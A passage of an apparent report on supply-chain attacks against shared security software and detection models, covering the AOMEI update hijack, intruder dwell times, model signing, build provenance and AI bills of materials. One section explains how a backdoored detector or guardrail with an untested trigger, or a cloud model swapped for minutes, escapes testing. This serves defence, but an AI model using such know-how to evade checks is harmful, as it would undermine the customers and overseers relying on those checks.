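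The $7.3 billion estimate is quite uncertain. The standard error is nearly half as large as the effect, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The estimate leaves out companies in Ukraine, where the attack did the most damage, and all unlisted firms.

Crosignani and colleagues found that the losses reached customers but not the customers' own customers, unlike the spreading infection in Leytes's simulation. Many of the affected firms used cash reserves or borrowed from banks, and they didn't cut jobs or investment.

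Customers that already had at least five suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit lost no profit, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of their assets. This supports the case for diversity, but moving cargo to another shipping line is easier than replacing a malware detector on every machine during an attack.

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies a case much closer to a shared security component. Attackers broke into a technology company that more than 50 American banks and credit unions relied on to send payments. The company shut down its systems to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. The paper keeps the company's name and the date confidential.

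On the first day, the total value of the payments these banks sent was 72% lower than a week earlier. Kotidis and Schreft compared the banks with others that paid the same recipients and attributed a 46% drop to the attack. About a quarter of the customers sent no payments that day, compared with 7% normally.

The attack had a tiny effect on the payment system as a whole. It disrupted 0.32% of the value of all Fedwire payments on the first day, and even the 72% figure would imply only about 0.5%. This is mainly because the very largest American banks, which send most of the money, didn't use this provider.

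The banks could also type payments into a website or, as a last resort, phone them in. These methods were slow, and staff needed authorisation in advance, but without them the disruption would have been more than twice as large. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening to give the banks more time.

Some of the damage spread to banks that normally received a lot of money from the provider's customers, leaving them short of cash. Smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones mostly borrowed from other lenders, so they could keep making their own payments and the shortage spread no further.

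None of the banks had a second provider. Kotidis and Schreft explain that keeping one wasn't practical because these companies sell expensive bundles of services that don't work with one another's systems. The banks already had a simple manual method, which helped. A bank can prepare a similar fallback for its fraud screen, such as a list of basic rules and a limit on large payments. These would catch less fraud than the usual model but would keep payments moving.

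The attack might have been much worse if the provider had served the biggest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated this using Fedwire payments from 2018. They assumed an attacked bank could receive money but not send any for a full day, and counted another bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far below their usual level. When one of the five most active banks stopped paying, banks holding an average of 38% of the rest of the system's assets became impaired. The version that Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee published in 2022 lowers this to 31%.

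The paper also uses confidential customer lists to simulate the failure of a provider that several large and medium-sized banks share. On average, 60% of the system became impaired. That figure comes from the earlier version and may also have changed. It is probably too high for a single day, because the simulation assumes that banks have no other way to pay. In the real attack, the banks still sent more than a quarter of their usual payment value on the worst day. Impaired banks in the simulation are also only short of cash, which the Federal Reserve can lend them.

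Small banks can also disrupt the most active ones if enough of them fail together. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, an attack on a well-chosen group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would have impaired at least one of the five most active banks. The group needed 24 banks on average. An attacker would find it hard to break into 24 banks separately on the right day, but compromising one provider that served all of them could give access to the whole group.

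These studies suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on which customers share the component and whether they can manage without it for a few days. But the studies all concern systems that visibly stopped working. Maersk's staff could see that their computers were down, and the banks switched to other ways of paying on the first day. A fraud screen with a backdoor would go on approving payments, including the attacker's. Nobody would switch to the manual rules or another vendor, so the losses would continue at every customer until somebody noticed.

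## Why a compromise is found late

A compromise can keep harming customers long after someone first notices it. The vendor must confirm the attack and warn its customers, who then have to clean their machines and replace any passwords and keys the attacker stole. An attack on the software company AOMEI in 2026 shows how long these steps can take.

### The AOMEI attack, April to July 2026

Hackers hijacked software updates from AOMEI, the Hong Kong company that makes Backupper, a backup program for Windows. Like a malware detector, Backupper runs constantly, can reach every file on the machine and regularly contacts its vendor, though it isn't a security product and the attack involved no detection model. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) quotes the researchers who found the attack as calling such an update channel "close to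 perfect cover."

Backupper regularly checks AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. The attackers altered two settings files on those servers so that any copy that checked in would download and run malware. A few minutes later, they put the original files back. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) explains that the attackers didn't need a flaw in the program, because it never verified who had written the settings files. The checksum supposed to prove a download was genuine was in one of those same files, so the attackers could change that too.

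Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) dates the campaign from April to July and says each alteration lasted five to ten minutes. Google's researchers had never seen a supply-chain attack with such short windows. They confirmed three alterations, lasting ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July, and think there were probably others.

The first evidence came from ManageEngine, whose endpoint product was one of the 16 in the AV-Comparatives test. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) reports that on 28 May the product recorded Backupper installing a remote-administration tool at two unrelated organisations in different countries. One of them asked ManageEngine about it on 7 June.

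ManageEngine warned AOMEI that month. By ManageEngine's account, AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit. AOMEI told Martin and Greig that it had fixed some possible weaknesses at the time but couldn't find the cause. The attackers struck at least twice more. In July, ManageEngine sent a report that gave the exact time of the tampering, and AOMEI then found traces of the intrusion in its server logs.

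On 20 October, AOMEI said it still hadn't identified or notified the customers whose machines had received the malware. Google had notified the victims it could identify on its own, who were in 11 countries.

| Event | Who can act | When it happened in the AOMEI attack |
|---|---|---|
| First tampering | The vendor, if it monitors its own servers | April, or 28 May for the first confirmed window |
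| First harm | The customer, if a separate tool watches the machine | 28 May at the latest |
| First suspicion | A customer, a security company or a researcher | By 7 June |
| Vendor's confirmation | The vendor | After the July report |
| Notice to customers | The vendor, or outsiders for any victims they can identify | Google notified some, but AOMEI had notified none by 20 October |
| Removal | The vendor on its servers, customers on their own machines | After the July report on the servers, and at unknown dates on customers' machines |
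| Replacement of stolen secrets | Whoever controls each password or key | Unknown |

The longest known delay came after AOMEI had found the cause. At least 11 weeks passed between the July report and AOMEI's statement that it had not notified anyone. By then the company had released a free detection tool and was urging users to scan their machines. A vendor can take both steps without knowing who the victims are. A legal deadline for notifying customers could shorten this delay, but if the deadline starts when the vendor learns of an attack, it would not shorten the time before that.

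### How many machines a short window reaches

Suppose every customer machine checks for updates once every P minutes, and the check times are spread evenly. If the attacker's version is available for T minutes, it reaches a fraction T/P of the machines, or all of them if T is longer than P.

| Length of window | Reached with hourly checks | Reached with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 0.3% |
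| 10 minutes | 17% | 0.7% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 2.8% |
| 72 minutes | 100% | 5% |

The last two rows match the compromise windows in the March attack on LiteLLM and the attack on cPGuard. Frequent checks bring customers new protection sooner but leave less time to withdraw a malicious update. A cloud service has no interval between checks, so every request a customer sends during the window goes to the altered version. In practice, checks cluster at certain times, such as when an office turns its computers on in the morning, so an attacker who knows the pattern can reach more customers than the table suggests.

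Several short windows can reach as many machines as one long one. If check times vary independently between windows, six ten-minute windows reach 67% of machines that check hourly, the same as one 40-minute window. AOMEI's three confirmed windows would have reached 31% of machines that check hourly and 1.5% of those that check daily.

Short windows help the attacker because each one closes before anyone can react. In October, a researcher reported the malicious version of LiteLLM within 27 minutes, which was quick, but every confirmed AOMEI window closed within ten minutes. Short windows don't make the attack much harder to catch by chance. A researcher who downloads the update file once a day has about a 4% chance of hitting at least one of the six short windows and a 2.8% chance of hitting the long one. To be sure of catching a five-minute alteration, somebody would have to download the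 file at least every five minutes and compare the copies.

A short window also doesn't limit how long the attacker keeps access to a machine. The ten-minute window on 28 May would have reached about 167 of 1,000 machines that check hourly. If nobody cleaned them before 20 October, the attacker would have had access to each for 145 days, or about 24,000 machine-days in total. An attack that reached all 1,000 machines but lasted a day on each would give the attacker 1,000 machine-days.

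### Why AOMEI's servers looked clean

When AOMEI first investigated, the files on its servers were probably genuine again, since the attackers restored the originals after each window. Checking the files on a server shows only what it is sending out at that moment. AOMEI's theory that someone was altering the files on their way to customers was wrong, but it would have explained how a customer could be infected when the server was clean.

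Most of the evidence on customers' machines was also gone. The program that installed the malware had deleted itself, and its fingerprint wasn't on VirusTotal. Santharam and colleagues found a matching sample only later, by searching for a product name inside the file. The attackers also ran their malware through a genuine, signed copy of the remote-administration tool. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* that defenders might mistake this for routine work by their own administrators.

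The surviving evidence was in records that other systems had made during the attack. ManageEngine's product had logged which program started which and where each file came from. These logs showed that the malware had arrived through Backupper's normal process for handling pop-ups. AOMEI's server logs also held traces, but the company couldn't find them until ManageEngine told it which time period to search.

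Such records are useful only if somebody keeps them long enough. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, warns in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the standard 90-day retention period for logs is too short for many intrusions. A customer who kept logs for 90 days and learned of the AOMEI attack when Google published its findings on 15 October could look back only to 17 July. Its logs would cover the window on 20 July but not the two earlier ones.

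A customer whose security software blocked the malware may still need to respond to the attack. During the July 20 window, the attackers also used an invisible pop-up to make machines send Windows password hashes to a server they controlled, which could succeed even if the malware failed. A scan of the machine wouldn't reveal the theft.

### A weakened detector gives no warning

The AOMEI attackers had to install something new, but a detection model with a planted weakness needs no extra program and doesn't crash the machine. Customers noticed CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update within minutes because their computers stopped working. By contrast, a user gets no alert when a detector misses a malicious file, just as with a harmless file.

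How soon customers learn of an error depends on its type. A false positive stops somebody's work, and that person complains. Customers also learn of a fraud screen's false negatives eventually, when cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. But few people who get a harmful prompt past a guardrail classifier will report it.

A vendor or customer can look for missed threats by regularly testing the detector on samples already known to be malicious. If a fault affects a share q of such samples, the chance that a random test of n samples includes at least one of them is

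1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If testers run 500 samples a week and a fault affects 0.1% of samples, the chance that at least one sample triggers it is 39% in one week and 95% over six weeks. But the testers also have to recognise the fault. A detector that normally misses 2% of threats will miss about ten of the 500 each week, and that number will often be three higher or lower by chance, so one extra miss would not look unusual.

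To show that the miss rate has risen from p₁ to p₂, the testers need many more samples. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of samples they need in each of the two periods is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% would take about 250,000 malicious samples before the change and another 250,000 after it. At 500 samples a week, collecting each set would take almost ten years.

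These calculations apply to a fault that affects random samples. If a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in the test set, q and the chance of finding the backdoor are both zero, however long testing continues. An attacker who used the backdoor only a dozen times a year would also have no visible effect on the miss rate in real use.

An inspection would find nothing wrong once the vendor's next release has overwritten the altered model. With a cloud guardrail, an attacker could in principle swap in a weakened model for ten minutes and then restore the original, as the AOMEI attackers did with their settings files. Nobody could examine the weakened model afterwards unless the vendor had saved every version it ran. Nobody has reported such an attack, but one would be hard to find, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

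### Who is in a position to notice

A single customer usually sees very little of an attack. In April 2026, attackers began adding malware to the installers of DAEMON Tools, a program for working with disc images. Kaspersky found affected machines in more than 100 countries, but saw the attackers send further malware to only about a dozen machines. Most users therefore had only a small, inconspicuous program on their machines, and the organisations that received further malware had no way of knowing about the other victims.

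The DAEMON Tools attack began on 8 April and was still under way when The Hacker News (2026) reported it in May. According to Neowin's *DAEMON TOOLS supply chain attack ongoing since April, thousands affected* (2026), the developer released a clean version on 5 May, reportedly within 12 hours. Nearly all of the delay of about four weeks therefore passed before anyone noticed the attack, and a faster repair would hardly have helped.

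Attackers can hide even longer by choosing who gets the malicious update. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* describes an attack on the text editor Notepad++ that lasted roughly six months. The attackers sent altered update responses only to selected users, so an ordinary user or researcher who checked for an update during the attack could have received the genuine one. The attackers also held credentials that still worked after the first clean-up.

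A company that collects reports from many customers can notice a pattern that no single customer would see. An organisation that finds an unexpected remote-administration tool may reasonably suspect its own staff or an ordinary break-in. ManageEngine saw the same sequence of events at two organisations that shared no administrators or infrastructure, so a compromise of the software they both used was a much better explanation.

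The vendor of a shared detector has far more data than any one customer. If each of 1,000 customers encounters 500 malicious files a week, the vendor can collect 250,000 samples in half a week, while one customer would need almost ten years. But the vendor has to know which files were malicious, and its own detector has labelled the missed ones harmless. It needs correct labels from another source, such as a customer's investigation or a rival's product. An attacker inside the vendor might also be able to alter the reports that customers' machines send back.

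Customers that rely on the compromised component for their alerts are the least able to notice the compromise. The AOMEI attack was discovered because one company's endpoint product was monitoring another company's software. If the attackers had taken over the endpoint product instead, they might have been able to stop it from recording their actions.

ManageEngine told Martin and Greig that the malware in the AOMEI attack would stop if it found certain security products on the machine. The attackers gave up those victims, presumably because these separate products were the most likely to expose the campaign.

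Outsiders can find an attack on an open-source product such as LiteLLM much faster than an attack on a closed detector, because anyone can read the code of a new open-source version.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Security companies publish statistics on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's figures come from the attacks it investigated in 2025. The blog Zerohunt, quoting the news site Help Net Security, breaks the same data down by who discovered the intrusion.

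IBM's latest annual study of the cost of data breaches (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Its figures, as given in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), include the time needed to contain the breach. The security vendor Cycode gives IBM's separate figure for supply-chain compromises.

| Cases | Time | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|
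| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days to detect | Median |
| Mandiant, victim found the intrusion itself | About 9 days to detect | Median |
| Mandiant, an outsider told the victim | 25 days to detect | Median |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days to detect | Median |
| Mandiant, intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor | 393 days to detect | Mean |
| IBM, all breaches | 183 days to identify, then 64 to contain | Mean |
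| IBM, supply-chain compromises | 258 days to identify and contain | Mean |

IBM's figures are much higher than Mandiant's partly because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases raise far more than they would Mandiant's median. The two studies also count different things. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 23% of the breaches IBM studied to human error and another 22% to IT failures, so almost half involved no malicious attack.

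Neither sample is typical of all intrusions. Mandiant's includes only organisations that discovered an attack and brought in Mandiant, and Zerohunt points out that such organisations tend to have good monitoring and experienced security staff. More importantly, both studies leave out undetected intrusions. Some of those may have lasted for years, so the true delays are probably longer than the published ones.

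In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The share was 44% among ransomware cases, because a criminal who wants a ransom has to make contact. Someone who planted a backdoor in a fraud model would want to stay hidden. The median time to discovery for espionage, 122 days, is therefore a better guide to how long a corrupted detector would go unnoticed than the overall median of 14 days, though both medians include only the cases that somebody discovered.

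Mandiant's overall median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* attributes most of the rise to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. In the same report, Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, says the rise likely reflects attackers' growing ability to evade defences. Better detection could also raise the median, because each old intrusion that investigators discover adds a long dwell time to the data. A three-day change is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

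Over the same period, the share of victims who first found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%, but the median delay for those who heard from outsiders rose from 11 days to 25. These changes would be consistent if organisations now find the easier cases themselves, leaving the harder ones for outsiders to find.

None of these statistics measures how long a corrupted detection model goes unnoticed. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. Both are weaknesses in the systems around the model, like those exploited in the recorded attacks on AI tools.

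### Whether AI is speeding up attacks or detection

Attackers are moving faster. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that leaves a minor alert for a few hours may therefore find that a more dangerous group already has access.

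That change can be explained without AI, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, which lets the second group start at once. Mandiant found attackers using AI for research, deception and writing malware, but concluded that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures.

IBM reports that a quarter of malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than a year earlier, and that most of these involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that advanced models can cut the time an attack takes from weeks to hours. But the breach figures don't show how much time AI saved the attackers.

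IBM, which sells security software, found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security identified and contained breaches 65 days sooner than those that didn't use them. That is about a quarter of the length of the average breach. However, companies that can afford a lot of security AI can probably also afford more analysts and better logging, so the AI may explain only part of the difference.

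Half of the breached organisations had AI agents for hunting threats and responding to attacks, yet the average time to identify and contain a breach rose by a few days. Defensive AI may be helping while attackers improve just as quickly, or it may be helping less than the 65-day difference suggests.

Mandiant's data ends in December 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, so neither measures the effect of the more capable models released since then. IBM surveyed the same organisations again in May, after reports about Anthropic's Mythos model, and 456 replied. Of these, 85% planned to spend more on security, but the published results don't show whether any were finding intruders sooner.

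## Proving where a model and its data came from

A customer usually can't tell from a detector's behaviour whether someone has altered it, but can check whether its file is the one the vendor released. The customer can also ask for a record of how the vendor built the model and what went into it.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can confirm they have the same 100-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters.

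A hash protects a customer only if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't change, unlike AOMEI's checksum.

A digital signature protects against an attacker who replaces both a file and its hash. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new hash.

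A transparency log is a public list of signatures that nobody can edit unnoticed. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, and outsiders could detect the change because they keep copies of it. Proving that an entry is on a list of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a list of a billion.

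The log lets the vendor watch for releases it didn't plan, though it doesn't prevent anyone from signing a malicious file. If update software rejected any file whose signature wasn't in the log, short attacks like the one on AOMEI would also be harder to hide. Even a five-minute release would leave an entry that investigators could find months later.

### Signing one model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, called OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the recommended way to use it. For a fictional malware detector called Tarn, the process would work as follows.

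1. When training ends, the signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.

2. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore, an open-source signing service, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The vendor therefore has no long-lived signing key for an attacker to steal.

3. The program signs the manifest, so a single signature covers all the files. It stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model unchanged.

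4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its public log and returns a proof that the entry is there. The vendor publishes all of these with the model.

5. Before loading Tarn, the customer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

The identity check is essential because anyone can sign a model in their own name. Security researchers have demonstrated the danger by uploading malicious models to Hugging Face under the name of Meta's Llama, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group.

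An OMS signature would also expose tampering with the wrapper or settings if the vendor keeps those files in the signed folder. Companies can use their own long-lived keys or a private copy of Sigstore instead of the public one, but a long-lived key can be stolen, and outsiders can't check a private log for suspicious entries.

Security vendors generally sign their finished packages already. Also signing the model straight after training would let them confirm that nobody had swapped it during testing and packaging.

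### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on the company's Granite models, but calls signing an experimental feature that may change in ways that break existing uses.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model with the uploader's identity at upload. In July 2026, Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software signs models and its servers check them, but also that the work with Kaggle was continuing, so it isn't clear how many models there are signed.

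Most users still have to choose to check a model's signature. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other machine-learning frameworks will eventually refuse to load a model that fails the check. Turning this on suddenly would break programs that rely on unsigned models. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) deals with the same problem for files that describe AI agents by recording which files lack a signature before starting to block them.

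These examples concern published models, mostly general-purpose ones, so they don't show whether makers of malware detectors or fraud screens sign their models separately from the finished product.

### Pinning a version

A customer can pin a product by configuring its software to accept only a file with a particular hash. Moving a version tag to a different file, as happened with Trivy, then doesn't change which file the customer gets. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends pinning but warns that a hash guarantees only that the customer gets the same file every time, not that a trusted party made it.

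Pinning detectors to a fixed hash is awkward because they need frequent updates, and somebody has to approve each new hash. Approving a hash only because it arrived through the update channel adds little except delay, though even a day's delay would outlast a short attack like the one on LiteLLM in October.

### Recording how a model was built

Build provenance records what went into a piece of software and how the vendor made it. The developer ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes it from a model signature, which confirms only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The main standard is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its levels for the build process set increasingly strict requirements:

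- **Level 0:** The vendor provides no provenance.
- **Level 1:** The vendor provides a record of the build, but someone who controls the build could falsify it.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service produces and signs the record.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building.

A provenance record might have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the official pipeline built and signed code from a lookalike repository. This would have worked only if the record named the repository the code came from and customers compared it with the official one. A record naming only the repository where the job started would have looked normal.

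For a detection model, the build is the training run. The provenance record should include the training settings and hashes of the training data, base model and training code. The training system should also record a hash of the finished weights, which would reveal whether an insider changed them before signing.

An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result has the same hash. This check often fails for neural networks because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. The small differences build up over millions of steps, so even without tampering, two runs of the same training process can produce different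 weights and therefore different hashes.

Engineers can force a fixed order, but this may slow training and usually requires the same hardware and software versions. Fixing the order is easier for small models such as decision trees, which some malware detectors use. For larger models, an auditor could compare the verdicts of two training runs instead of their hashes. But runs without tampering also disagree on some files, and the comparison could miss a backdoor, as an ordinary test can.

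### Hardware attestation and proofs of training

Hardware attestation uses a processor to show which program it is running. The processor keeps the program in protected memory, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A training program running this way can produce a signed statement linking its data, code and settings to the finished weights. A customer then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, but not every administrator at the vendor.

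*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions three frameworks for proving where a model and its data came from. Atlas records a model's history using protected hardware and transparency logs. Laminator produces verifiable statements about a model's properties, and AICert links the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model.

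Attestation seems practical for a small detector that a vendor can train on one machine. It is harder for a large language model, whose training may use thousands of processors that must all be protected and checked. Researchers have also broken several protected-memory designs, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, which an insider in a data centre may be able to do.

Attestation could be particularly useful for cloud guardrails, which customers can't inspect. If the service attested to the hash of the model that answered each request, a customer could detect a substituted model even if it ran for only ten minutes. The customer would still need to know which hash to expect.

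A proof of training would let an outsider verify the training run without relying on special hardware. In one approach, the vendor saves the weights at regular intervals and an auditor repeats some of the stages in between. If an insider tampered with one of 1,000 stages, an auditor who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of including that stage. Starting with the stages where the weights changed most would improve the odds, but an insider could spread the changes over many stages. The auditor also has to allow for rounding differences, which leaves room for small alterations.

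A purely mathematical proof could cover every stage without revealing the training data. Producing one takes far more computation than the training, so this isn't yet realistic for large models.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the vendor trained the model in the stated way on the stated data, and it would still be valid if some of that data was poisoned. The proof would also have to show where the random numbers used in training came from, to rule out the kind of rigging that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

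### A bill of materials for a detector

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. Ordinary software inventories list code libraries but don't fully cover datasets and models, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added fields for them. A short inventory for Tarn might contain these entries, with types from CycloneDX:

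| Component | Type | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn 4.2, the detection model | machine-learning-model | Vendor, release date, hash of the weights |
| Fell-small 1.1, the base model | machine-learning-model, listed as Tarn's ancestor | Publisher, hash, licence |
| Customer samples, October 2026 | data | 400,000 files, dataset hash. Analysts labelled 3%, and Tarn 4.1 labelled the rest |
| Public samples, October 2026 | data | 1.2 million files from a site where anyone can upload, dataset hash. Labelled harmful if at least ten antivirus engines flagged them |
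| tarn-loader 2.7, the loading code | library | Hash, accepted model formats |
| Blocking thresholds | file | Hash, date of last change |

A customer could learn from this inventory that three-quarters of Tarn's training data comes from a public site and has labels from antivirus engines, so Tarn may be vulnerable to the mislabelling attack that Yang, Wang and colleagues tested. The previous version of Tarn labelled most of the other files, so a file that it wrongly passed could go into the new training data as harmless. If somebody discovers a backdoor in Fell-small, every customer with the inventory can quickly find out that Tarn was built on it.

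Dataset hashes also matter because a dataset's contents may change while its name stays the same. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that an inventory should tie a model to its exact data cryptographically.

But an inventory contains only what its author knows and chooses to include. A poisoned dataset has just as valid a hash as a clean one. Attackers can also learn from published label sources where to plant their samples, so a vendor might reasonably share those sources only with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

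### Official guidance

The most detailed official list of what an AI inventory should contain comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose members include the American agency CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries. The minimum contents include the model's hash, the earlier models it derives from, and, for each dataset, a hash, the sources, and the steps used to collect and label the data. If the person writing the inventory can't access a model file to hash it, they should record the hash as unknown.

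The list is voluntary, and the group cautions that an inventory isn't enough by itself. Organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories, so that they can use a warning about a component to find the products that contain it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies issued broader guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. The partners included agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, according to Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026). TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and that organisations should use it to decide what to ask of vendors. An earlier guide from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and international partners deals specifically with protecting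 AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

In July, CISA and its partners also published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates their advice on inventories for software in general. ASD's ACSC notes that AI systems and cloud services may need additional fields.

### How complete real inventories are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% of the inventories listed any dataset. Almost all included a description of the model, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text.

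The scores overstate how useful the inventories are. Every inventory earned 20 points for basic items, such as the format name and a serial number, that give no information about how the model was made. The section on the model itself, which includes its datasets and limitations, was only 20% complete on average.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps, though. It found no intended use or performance metric for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe given how many Hugging Face pages report test results. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

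These inventories came from public web pages, so they don't show what a security vendor could produce from its own records. A vendor could collect the information during training, as the research tool AIBoMGen does. Another tool, *AIGen* (2026), combines data from training systems with text from a language model. In early tests on eight projects, it was accurate for structured fields but less so for written descriptions.

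### Which practices catch which attacks

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend different defences for different attackers, such as signed files against tampering by suppliers, and separation of duties and audit logs against insiders. The table shows how the practices described here apply to attacks on a shared detector, assuming someone carries out the checks.

| Attack | What could catch it | What would miss it |
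|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons the training data | Nothing here directly, but a bill of materials helps to find affected models later | Signatures, pinning, provenance, attestation |
| A supplier hides a backdoor in a base model | Nothing here directly, but a bill of materials shows which products use the model | Signatures, pinning, provenance, attestation |
| An insider edits the weights before signing | Provenance or attestation that recorded the original hash | Signatures, pinning |
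| An intruder swaps a file on the update server | Signatures, pinning | A checksum stored on the same server |
| An intruder changes the wrapper or settings after signing | A signature over the whole package | A signature over the weights alone |
| An intruder moves a version tag | Pinning | A check of the version number |
| An intruder steals the signing key | A monitored log, or provenance signed with a different key | Signatures |
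| An intruder takes over the release process | Provenance that names the true source, or a monitored log | Signatures |
| An intruder swaps a cloud model | Attestation by the running service | Any check on files the customer holds |
| An attacker evades an unaltered model | Nothing here | All of these practices |

Signatures would be most useful against attacks like the one on AOMEI, in which intruders control a server but not the signing key. They help much less against someone who controls the release process, and not at all if the model was poisoned before the vendor signed it.

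### If attackers can forge signatures

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for attackers to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether any signature schemes are affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

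The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, rather than several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

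An attacker who could forge a vendor's signature could make a fake update look genuine without stealing a key. They would still need a way to deliver the update, such as control of an update server or its traffic. Pinning doesn't rely on the signature, so it would still protect customers as long as the hash function remained secure.

A security vendor can't fix this just by signing new releases differently, because the software on customers' machines needs an update before it can recognise the new signatures. The software checks that update using the old signatures, so the vendor needs to send it while they are still trustworthy. Machines that are offline or no longer receive updates will miss it.

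Some new signature schemes will prove insecure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. While switching algorithms, a vendor could sign each update with both the old and the new one and have its software require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms to forge an update, though the signatures would be larger and require a little more checking.

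## Testing a model's behaviour and releasing updates in stages

An untampered update from the right vendor can still do widespread damage. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The file contained rules describing suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike's Falcon security software uses alongside its machine-learning detection models.

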